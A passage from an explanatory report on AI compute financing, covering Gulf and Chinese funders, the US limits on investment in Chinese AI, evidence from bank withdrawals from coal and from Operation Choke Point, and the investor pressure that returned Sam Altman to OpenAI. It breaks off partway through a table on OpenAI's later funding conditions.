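Gulf funds also buy shares in American developers, so they could replace Western investors who refuse to invest. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a possible OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The whole round would buy between half and three-quarters of a gigawatt, or cover about a tenth of the $278 billion that OpenAI expects to spend beyond its income through 2030. Gulf funds could therefore fund OpenAI for a while, but they probably couldn't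 replace all its other investors.

A developer can also refuse money, though this has proved hard to sustain. In July 2025 *Wired* published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators. He thought the company should seek it anyway, because staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round in February 2026.

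### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Chinese developers get little of their money from Western lenders. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At American prices, that would pay for about 1.3 GW. The three-year total is a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026 alone. Alibaba later said it would raise the amount.

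Most of the money comes from Alibaba's own businesses and savings but, like the American hyperscalers, it has begun to spend more than it earns. In the quarter to September 2025 its free cash flow was about minus 22 billion yuan ($3 billion), partly because it was spending heavily on fast delivery. In September it sold $3.2 billion of interest-free convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and set aside about 80% of the proceeds for its cloud business. International investors could have refused to buy the bonds, but the sale raised only about 6% of the planned $53 billion, and Alibaba could have borrowed from Chinese banks instead.

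ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok, pays for its computing in a similar way. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, about half of it on AI chips.

DeepSeek began with much less. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade Chinese shares. In 2021 High-Flyer spent about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a cluster with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and at first took no outside investors, so a lender or venture capital firm with doubts about the company could not have restrained it by refusing money.

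DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Its technical report puts the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so it is a poor guide to the cost of owning a cluster. But DeepSeek's example shows how a small developer with one wealthy backer, in this case the hedge fund High-Flyer, could build a strong model without going to the capital markets. High-Flyer's 10,000 chips would draw about 8 MW, less than 1% of the power of Colossus 2, and no hedge fund could buy a cluster the size of Colossus 2 so easily.

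### State funds, banks and share sales in China

The Chinese government has put its largest sums into making chips. Its third national semiconductor fund, created in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, state-owned banks and other public investors. In January 2025 it helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. The same month, the state-controlled Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) in loans and other support over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. Only some of that money will pay for clusters.

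Private developers have also started to sell shares to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese model developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million, which together would pay for 30 MW of capacity. Anthropic's public offering in November raised about 70 times as much.

US government disapproval did not stop Zhipu from selling shares to investors in Hong Kong. A year before the sale, the US government had put the company on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it with technology without a license. The US government also has separate rules against some American investment in Chinese AI.

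Chinese groups are shorter of advanced chips than of money. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of high-end chips, and had never been money. The United States has restricted those sales since October 2022 and changed the rules several times. In December 2025 it said it would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip. The Chinese government also limits purchases. In 2025 it told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia products, partly to increase demand for Chinese chips.

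Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei has the money and political support to build a bigger one, so its main constraint is probably how many good chips it and its suppliers can make.

Chinese groups depend on foreign lenders when they rent computing abroad. ByteDance, for example, uses data centers in Malaysia, where it can get Nvidia chips that it couldn't import into China. The owners of such sites borrow from international banks, which could refuse to finance a building meant for a Chinese tenant. Malaysian and Chinese banks could replace some of that lending.

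### Who would still be building

If Western lenders refused to finance frontier clusters, OpenAI, Oracle and the neoclouds would be hurt most. Anthropic could keep going longer because it has so much cash from shareholders, but some of its suppliers borrow. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would have to slow their spending to what their cash flow could cover, while Microsoft would barely be affected at first.

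In the Gulf, a refusal to lend would affect projects that need foreign partners. It could delay Oracle's part of Stargate UAE, for instance, if Oracle had to borrow for it. In China, Alibaba would lose a minor source of money, while a developer like the early DeepSeek would be unaffected. In both regions, US export licenses are a much stronger restraint than anything a bank could do.

If lenders refused to finance new clusters, they would also push developers that couldn't pay for their own back to renting from the hyperscalers, which could cut them off. Google and Meta, however, train frontier models on clusters they control and could pay for the next ones themselves. A lenders' boycott would probably increase these two companies' share of the world's computing, and no lender or cloud company could stop them.

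## United States limits on investment in Chinese AI

The financiers described so far chose whether to fund a developer, but a government can forbid them to. Since January 2, 2025, the United States has barred American investors from buying stakes in some Chinese AI companies and has required them to report other purchases. The policy deliberately restricts capital to hold AI developers back, though its stated concern is Chinese military, surveillance and cyber power rather than accidents with powerful models.

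The rule carries out an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023. It covers companies in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. The full text is in the US Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

### Who must comply, and for which companies

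The rule binds American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making a banned investment. An American firm that manages a Cayman Islands fund counts as the fund's parent. American executives at foreign firms can't approve a banned deal, but the firm may go ahead if they take no part in the decision.

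A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or registration in China, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. American investors face a ban, a duty to report, or neither, depending on what the company develops. For AI models, the rule relies mainly on the number of computational operations used in training. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a replacement rule that drops this criterion.

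| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^24 operations | Ban | Ban |
| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report | Ban |
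| A smaller model intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Report | Ban |
| A smaller model for most other civilian uses | No restriction | Ban |

A common way to estimate the operations used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token (a word fragment) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the level for a ban. If computing were the only test, an American investor buying a stake in V3's developer would only have had to report the purchase.

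Another clause bans investment in a company that develops, installs, sells or produces a supercomputer with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision computing power, or 100 of double-precision, in 41,600 cubic feet or less. One petaflop is a million billion operations a second. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the limit, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains. The clause can therefore cover a Chinese developer that owns its cluster but not one that rents the same chips from a cloud company, because the renter installs nothing.

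### Shares, convertible debt and loans

Buying a covered company's shares or convertible debt counts as an investment under the rule, and later converting that debt into shares counts as a second investment. A loan counts only if it gives the lender a share of profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar rights that usually belong only to owners.

This is a large gap, because debt pays for so much of a cluster's cost. This rule would not stop an American bank from lending a Chinese developer $1 billion against its chips at a normal interest rate. A share pledge of the kind CoreWeave's lenders hold would be harder to enforce. The bank could accept the pledge, but taking over the shares after a default would count as buying them, with some exceptions for older pledges and for minor members of a lending group.

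The rule might cover a chip lease like the one between Valor and xAI. It applies to an American who buys or leases out assets in China knowing that this will result in a Chinese company carrying on one of the listed activities. A loan for the same chips would not meet that description.

### An American fund and a Beijing developer

Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to pay $50 million for 5% of a private AI developer in Beijing. The developer is training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The fund's lawyers would go through these steps:

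1. The fund is organized in the United States, so the rule applies. Investing through a Cayman Islands fund that it manages would not help.
2. The developer has its headquarters in Beijing, so it counts as Chinese wherever it is registered.
3. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the level for a ban. The model probably doesn't have to be finished, because the rule's definition of "develop" includes design and testing.
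4. The fund can't escape by not asking about the model. The Treasury considers what an investor could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", and evasive answers from the developer count as a warning sign.
5. The fund is buying shares, which the rule covers. A convertible note would lead to the same result.
6. No exception fits. The fund made no binding commitment before January 2025, it isn't buying out all the Chinese owners, and the shares aren't publicly traded.
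7. The fund can ask the Treasury for an exemption in the national interest. Without one, it has to drop the deal.

If the fund bought the stake anyway, the Treasury could fine it up to $100 million, which is twice the value of the deal, and force it to sell the stake. Deliberate violations can also bring up to 20 years in prison.

If the model needed only 5 × 10^24 operations, the fund could buy the stake without the Treasury's approval and report it within 30 days after closing.

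If the developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, in Hong Kong or anywhere else, the fund could buy them without reporting anything, as long as it gained no special rights, such as a board seat. Zhipu and MiniMax have both been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so this rule does not stop Americans from buying their shares on the exchange, though other sanctions might. It is less clear whether the exception covers shares bought in a public offering before trading starts, because it applies to a security that "trades". McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) discusses further guidance that the Treasury issued in December 2025.

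A fund that buys existing shares on an exchange pays another shareholder, not the developer. But strong demand for the shares helps the developer sell new ones at a higher price.

### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The program was first created by an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress wrote it into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. According to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the act also lets the president impose sanctions on the foreign companies concerned.

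Congress left the technical definitions to the Treasury, which published its proposed rule on October 22, 2026. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the act names supercomputing and hypersonic systems as covered sectors, and the Treasury added biotechnology. The public can comment until December 7, and the final rule is due by March 13, 2027. The 2024 rule and its computing thresholds apply until the new rule takes effect.

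The proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop a "super intelligence system", the Treasury's new term for any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of the technology, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single computing benchmark. The new definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots and drones.

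A flat ban is easier to apply, since the California fund could skip the estimate in step 3. But it is also much less precise, because a startup whose small model sorts parcels would face the same ban as a frontier developer.

The exception for publicly traded shares seems likely to survive. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the proposal excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases, and would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026), a weaker source, says that smaller investments would be exempt from the reporting requirement but not from the bans.

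### What happened to American investment

American investors once had a large part in funding Chinese AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 in which Americans invested in Chinese AI companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion from American and other investors, or 37% of everything Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

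Much of the fall came more than two years before the rule took effect. American venture investment in China across all industries dropped about 70%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. Beijing had begun a campaign against its large internet companies in late 2020 and tightened supervision of overseas share listings in 2021, which made it harder for foreign investors to sell their stakes at a profit.

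Some investors may also have left because they expected American restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* traces proposals in Congress back to 2016. In June 2023, two months before Biden's order, the American venture firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese business, which became HongShan. The split removed an American firm from the market, but HongShan, an experienced investor, kept investing in Chinese AI companies.

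Investors filed about 100 reports, for AI and semiconductors together, in the 21 months from January 2025, according to the US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This is the best official figure for the period. In 2024 the Treasury had estimated that the rules might cover up to 318 deals a year, or about 560 over 21 months. The number of reports filed was less than a fifth of that upper estimate.

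The rule did not necessarily stop the other four-fifths. The estimate was an upper limit based on deals from about 2021 to 2023, when investment was higher. It also included deals that would turn out to be banned or not covered, and some investors may have failed to report.

The only penalty announced so far under the Outbound Investment Security Program is a $200,000 fine against Amidi, whose Chinese fund bought a $92,478 stake in the robotics and AI company Noematrix in April 2025. Amidi failed to report the purchase, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The purchase itself was legal, although the new proposal would probably ban it. The fine was more than twice the value of the stake, so it may make other small investors more careful.

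The best-known disputed deal is the American venture firm Benchmark's 2025 investment in Manus, a Chinese startup whose AI agents run largely on models trained by other companies. The Treasury reviewed the investment but, according to Rhodium Group, struggled to justify the review after Manus moved to Singapore. The new proposal would make such a move less useful, because a company would still count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or if a Chinese person could direct its management.

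American investors have also continued to put money into Chinese AI under earlier commitments. They can still pay binding commitments they made to a fund before January 2025, and venture funds often draw on such commitments over several years, so the rule's full effect may not be visible yet. Developers have also raised money from Chinese state funds and banks, and through share sales in Hong Kong.

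### Is the money what matters?

The Treasury conceded in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace Americans in banned deals. This would be a serious objection to the limits if only money mattered.

The Treasury says that American investors bring not only money but also a better reputation, help with management, access to talent and markets, and easier access to further financing. A startup that loses a well-known American venture firm may raise the same sum elsewhere in China without gaining the same contacts. This also helps explain the exceptions, since people who buy shares on an exchange or make ordinary loans rarely advise the company or introduce it to customers.

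That argument was probably stronger ten years ago. China now has experienced venture investors, including HongShan. DeepSeek built a leading model without outside investors, so neither American money nor American advice was essential. The contacts may matter more to a new company that wants foreign customers, as Manus did.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". His comparison is hard to support with the evidence so far, because Chinese developers are shorter of chips than of money.

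The Treasury estimated that investors would spend a total of $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year complying with the rule. This estimate excludes the profits they give up, which the Treasury expected to be small because they could invest elsewhere. A flat ban on investment in AI and much of biotechnology would cost them more. It could also give an advantage to European and other foreign companies, which could still invest in China. Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules for this reason.

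Foreign funds may also become reluctant to employ Americans, because the proposal would require American executives at foreign companies to report certain deals they direct and stay out of banned ones. China is building its own controls on outbound investment, so a wider American ban could add to tension between the two countries.

Enforcement has been light, with one small fine in almost two years. Congress has authorized $150 million a year for the Treasury for two years but has not yet appropriated the money. Ryan Majerus, a former American trade official, expects the new rules to "put more teeth" into the program.

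### Using the same design at home

If one financier refuses to invest, a competitor can take its place, but under a ban every American competitor must refuse too. The investors don't have to agree about the danger, or even believe in it.

But the ban applies only to those under American jurisdiction. JPMorgan Chase, Deutsche Bank and Sumitomo Mitsui helped arrange CoreWeave's May 2026 loan. If the United States banned such loans using this rule's definitions, JPMorgan could not make them anywhere. Deutsche Bank and Sumitomo Mitsui could still lend from their head offices, but not through their American subsidiaries or people in the United States.

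A similar law aimed at American developers would reach more of their funding, because so many of their financiers are American. It would have to cover loans, leases and guarantees as well as equity, which made up only about 2% of the financing for Anthropic's first chip lease. It would also have to apply to earlier commitments, or lenders could keep paying out loans they had already signed.

The United States restricts investment in Chinese AI partly because it cannot regulate Chinese developers. At home, Congress could directly limit what a developer trains, regardless of how the developer paid for its cluster.

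## Coal and payday lending: what happened when banks refused an industry

Banks have refused to serve some lawful industries on social or political grounds, and economists have measured the results, though no lender is known to have refused to finance a frontier cluster for fear of what might be trained on it. Coal companies borrowed less after many of their banks stopped lending to them, and some closed power plants early. When American officials pressed banks to drop gun dealers, tobacco sellers and other businesses, most of those businesses found new banks.

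### Banks that left coal

After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, many large banks announced that they would limit or end lending to coal mines and coal-fired power plants. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) compared the policies of 82 banks with the loans and bonds of 486 companies that together produce about three-quarters of the world's coal. They estimate that the banks with such policies had previously supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt.

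Some policies forbade much more than others. Green and Vallee listed 14 possible deals, such as a project loan for a new power plant, and scored each policy by the share it would forbid. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14, or two of the 14 deals. Barclays, whose policy tightens in stages until 2030, will reach 0.93.

Green and Vallee compared what different banks lent to the same coal company in the same year, and found that banks with stronger coal policies lent it less. The company's own need for money can't explain that difference. They needed this comparison because a bank's lending might fall after it adopts a policy simply because coal companies want to borrow less.

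The company might still have borrowed the missing money elsewhere. To check, Green and Vallee calculated how exposed each company was to the policies, based on where it had borrowed from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed:

exposure = sum over all its banks of (bank's share of past borrowing × strength of bank's policy)

A company that had borrowed half its money from Barclays and half from MUFG would have an exposure of about 0.54 once both policies were fully in force. Green and Vallee compared companies like this with others of similar size in the same country whose banks had weaker policies or none.

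Green and Vallée estimated in a January 2024 draft that companies borrowed 20% less a year if their exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies. In slides from that September, they put the fall at about 15%. The more exposed companies also had less long-term debt and fewer assets. After 2015, the same difference in exposure made a power plant 41% more likely to close in any given year, which would raise a 2% chance of closing to 2.8%, for example. Exposure had made no difference to closures before 2015, which suggests that the more exposed plants were not simply going to close sooner anyway.

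The exposed companies did not borrow noticeably more from banks without policies, and they did not sell more shares. The September slides contain weak evidence that they borrowed a little more from lenders other than banks.

The slides also show that nine banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America, withdrew $282 million when the American coal company CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line. Four of the five remaining banks increased their share and five new ones joined, but together they replaced only half of that money, so the new credit line was for $260 million. The new lenders were small, and none put in more than $35 million.

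### How far the policies went

Borrowing fell most at small companies. In the January draft, a typical difference in exposure reduced borrowing by about 36% at small coal companies and 14% at large ones, though the 14% figure could be due to chance.

Many policies also had large gaps. As of 2020, 73% of banks with a policy would have refused a new customer a project loan for a new coal plant, but only 19% would have refused a general loan to an existing customer that got a fifth of its revenue from coal power. A bank policy against financing frontier clusters could have the same gap. It might forbid lending to a company set up to buy chips but still allow a loan like SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan, which the borrower can spend as it likes.

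Narrow policies seem to achieve little. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, which mines coal by blasting away the tops of mountains. On average, neither the banks' lending nor the mining changed much, though larger banks and those under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. The paper concludes that banks announced the policies because they were under pressure and wanted to improve their environmental reputations.

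Even the broader policies did not shrink the whole industry. Green and Vallee compared companies more exposed to the policies with less exposed ones, and world coal production was still growing when they wrote. Their draft estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions, but the published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons. *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), by the campaign group Urgewald, reports that bank financing for coal has been rising again and totaled more than $385 billion over three years. A boycott of AI developers could likewise shrink some developers while the industry keeps growing.

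### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, a program that pressed banks to drop customers in industries it considered high-risk. Its stated concern was fraud, but critics in Congress accused officials of acting on moral and political objections to legal businesses. The department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment companies between February and August 2013. It ended the program in 2017.

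*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million from large banks. It identified 11 banks that the program had targeted, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Beforehand, the targeted banks looked much like the others in size, profits and lending to the disfavored industries, so the paper could treat the choice of banks as close to random. It followed 5,670 firms that sold guns, tobacco, pharmaceuticals, online gambling and similar products.

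Payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at high interest, were among the program's main targets, but the study excludes them along with all other financial firms. Few of them borrowed from the large banks in the data anyway. So the study can't show whether payday lenders found other banks. It also covers only loans, though the program put pressure on payment services too.

The targeted banks cut the credit they offered to small and medium-sized firms in these industries by about 10%, but did not cut credit to large firms. The rate at which they ended relationships with affected firms nearly doubled. The affected firms then started new relationships with other banks at a rate 74% higher than before. On average, their total credit, debt, profits and investment did not change.

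Small firms that already had a lot of debt did lose a modest amount of credit, and small firms in general had to accept shorter loans and pledge collateral more often. Sachdeva and colleagues warn that their findings might not apply to a ban on all lending to an industry. According to the University of Rochester, where one of them works, the researchers believe such restrictions work only if broad and coordinated.

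### Insurers and American coal mines

A newer study, of insurers rather than banks, supports the coal result. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) uses public-records requests to identify the insurers of each American coal mine. The July 2026 version reports that insurers that adopted a policy against coal then reduced the number of mines they covered by 16% relative to other insurers. Other insurers replaced most of the lost insurance relationships, but about 36% had no replacement.

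Mines whose insurers adopted such policies became 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned, compared with an average rate of 11%. The law requires mines to have insurance, so an owner who can't get it has to close even a profitable mine. The typical mine had about two insurers at a time, which made each hard to replace.

An AI developer doesn't need a lender's permission to run a cluster it has already paid for. Insurers might have more power over a cluster that someone else has financed. xAI has to pay for insurance on its leased chips, and lenders generally require borrowers to insure their collateral. If every insurer refused to cover the cluster, the developer could be in breach of its contracts even if it had made every payment. But the financiers could waive the requirement, and they would have good reason to if the developer was paying on time.

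### How a frontier cluster compares

| | Coal companies | Choke Point firms | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders that withdrew | Source of 60% of past debt | 11 large banks | None on safety grounds |
| Size of borrowing | $400 million (CONSOL's credit line) | $3.9 million (median firm) | $34.5 billion and $63 billion (Anthropic's chip leases) |
| Life of the main assets | Decades for a power plant | Varies | About five years for chips, longer for buildings |
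| Next need to borrow | When loans and bonds fall due | After about four years, on average | For the next cluster |

The clearest difference between coal and Choke Point is how many lenders were left. If lenders that supplied a share *s* of an industry's debt withdraw, the others can fill the gap only by multiplying their own lending:

required increase = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

If lenders who supply 20% of the money leave, the rest have to lend 1.25 times as much as before to fill the gap. If lenders who supply 60% leave, as in coal, the rest have to lend 2.5 times as much, assuming the departing lenders stop completely. Banks alone probably could not create a gap that large for a frontier developer. Investment firms such as Apollo, Blackstone and Pimco supply so much of the money that they would have to refuse too.

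Banks' refusal to lend has more effect when the loan is large. A gun shop that needs $4 million can go to any of hundreds of banks. CONSOL's five new lenders contributed an average of $21 million, and funding Anthropic's first chip lease would take more than 1,600 contributions of that size. National banks in the United States generally can't lend more than 15% of their capital to one borrower, so small banks couldn't make up the difference by taking larger shares.

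But one of the largest investors can replace many other firms. If half of the 20 or so banks behind Oracle's New Mexico campus had refused, the rest would have had to lend about $1.8 billion each instead of $900 million. Pimco could have covered the whole gap of about $9 billion, since it bought nearly $18 billion of the notes for Meta's Hyperion. AI developers also have rich suppliers, such as Broadcom, that will lend to them or guarantee their debts, and few coal companies could expect such help.

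A coal plant can run for decades, and its owner may need to borrow several times in that period for repairs, upgrades and debts that fall due. Lenders can refuse each time. AI chips have a shorter useful life, and a developer that repays its chip loans in installments never has to refinance them. Lenders therefore have most of their power over that developer's cluster before they sign the loans.

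Lenders have little power over a borrower that needs to refinance if it can turn to other lenders. The loans in the Choke Point study lasted 46 months on average, so many of the firms must have needed new ones during the four years it covers, and most got them. A frontier developer soon needs money for its next cluster, so if nearly all large lenders refused, they could quickly limit its growth, though its existing machines would keep running.

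To restrain AI developers, a refusal by lenders would have to form faster than the one against coal. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said its banking relationships were strong. By 2023, after banks had been adopting coal policies for years, he complained that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside money. A developer could buy a set of chips, pay for them and wear them out in the time between the Paris agreement in 2015 and his 2020 remark.

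Green and Vallee also expect refusals to have little effect on companies that can pay from their own earnings. The richest hyperscalers can do this, while OpenAI and the neoclouds are more like the small coal companies. The credit squeeze of autumn 2026 also hurt weaker borrowers most.

### State laws and the coal antitrust case

The coal policies provoked a political reaction, especially in states that produce fossil fuels. A 2021 Texas law bars state and local governments from signing many kinds of contracts with companies that "boycott" the energy industry, and a companion law protects the gun industry. Several large banks then left the Texas municipal bond market, and the economists Garrett and Ivanov found that towns and school districts there paid more to borrow as a result. In 2024, a business group challenged the energy law in court as a violation of free speech.

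These Texas laws do not protect AI developers, but the legislature could pass a similar law that covers them. It might want to, because the state has several of the largest AI sites. A bank that refused AI loans would then have to weigh the danger it saw against the fees it earned from Texas governments.

Florida went further in 2023 with a law that requires banks to judge customers by impartial, measurable standards of risk and restricts refusals based on a customer's line of business. A bank that turned away every frontier AI developer could face a complaint there, even though the law was not written with AI in mind. It is unclear how far a state can impose such rules on federally chartered banks.

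Antitrust law is a greater obstacle to lenders and investors refusing an industry together. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own large stakes in competing coal producers. The states allege that the firms used those stakes to push the producers to cut output and so raised the price of coal. The firms denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead.

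That case concerns shareholders, but American law also forbids lenders to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A bank may generally decide on its own not to lend to a developer, but if ten competing banks agree not to, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. Concern for safety might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

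The banks could instead each publish a policy, as they did with coal, and hope that others followed. This is safer legally, but no bank could be sure that its refusal would do more than lose it a customer. Joint climate commitments have also proved fragile. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with climate goals, had 145 banks with over 40% of the world's banking assets when Sachdeva and colleagues wrote. The largest American members left around the end of 2024, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

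### The 2025 order on access to banking

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). The term means refusing or restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". Banks are supposed to base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". The order names Operation Choke Point as an example of what it is meant to prevent. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) notes that the order affects more kinds of financial institution than a rule from the end of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold.

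The order directs bank regulators to look for such practices and to fine or otherwise penalize banks that have broken an existing law. It does not itself make refusing a loan illegal. A bank could probably defend turning down an AI developer if it could show that the danger threatened repayment, for instance because a serious accident might lead the government to shut the developer down. The bank would be at greater risk of a penalty if its only stated reason was that nobody should build such models.

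A joint refusal would be harder to defend, because several banks that turned away every frontier developer under the same policy would struggle to show that they had assessed each one individually. Yet the coal and Choke Point studies suggest that a refusal needs to be broad to have much effect.

Two of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have since limited their own powers. A final rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, bars them from criticizing a bank over "reputation risk" (Federal Register, 2026). It also bars them from encouraging a bank to drop a customer solely because the customer is involved in a lawful but politically disfavored business that they think could harm the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's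 *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

The rule places no obligations on banks (FDIC, 2026), so a bank can still decide that lending to a certain developer would damage its reputation. But officials at these two agencies could not repeat Operation Choke Point against AI developers by warning banks about their reputations. They could still tell a bank that it had lent too much to the AI industry, which is an ordinary credit risk. The bank would then have to cut back whether or not its borrowers' models were dangerous.

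## Whether investors and lenders would refuse on safety grounds

The legal obstacles to a joint refusal matter only if some financiers want to refuse, and so far none is known to have refused over safety concerns. The closest thing to a test came at OpenAI in November 2023, when a board with some safety concerns removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors helped to bring him back. Investors in later funding rounds made their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure, so financiers can impose conditions on a leading developer.

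### How investors helped bring Altman back

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no shares in it. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". It relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In the report, Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Safety was therefore one of the board's concerns, but not the reason it gave in public.

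Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, reported that by Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors were working to reinstate Altman and looking for new directors. They had no formal right to do either. Most of the venture firms had bought in that April, in a deal that gave them a share of profits but no control, and Fortune (2023) noted that this left them few options. They had other ways to apply pressure, however.

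| | Formal rights | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Share of profits, license to the technology, a say in decisions affecting its commercial use | Could hire the staff and hold back money and computing |
| Venture investors | Share of profits | Could drop a planned share purchase or sue the board |
| Staff | None over the board | Could leave for Microsoft |

Thrive was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the April valuation. It was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, and BNN Bloomberg reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money. Dropping the offer would mainly have hurt employees who hoped to sell. Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI itself, which ran on Microsoft's computers and was still relying on the investment Microsoft had promised.

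Microsoft then offered a job to everyone at OpenAI, and hundreds of employees said they would go. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board voted to reinstate him. Sutskever, who changed his vote, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. The staff's threat was probably decisive, because mass departures could have ruined the company within days, while a shortage of money would have taken longer. But the threat was credible largely because Microsoft, an investor, was ready to hire them all.

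The investors were protecting their own interests. Beltran (2023) reported that the venture firms feared OpenAI would become worthless if Altman moved to Microsoft. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he also wanted to keep Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from joining Google or xAI or starting a new company.

Natasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss Altman and resigned after his return, testified that the nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". That was formally true, since no investor could overrule the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, Piedmont Exedra reported.

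### Money tied to a new structure

In later funding rounds, investors put their demands into contracts.

| Date | Money | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion, at a valuation of $157 billion | OpenAI restructures within two years |
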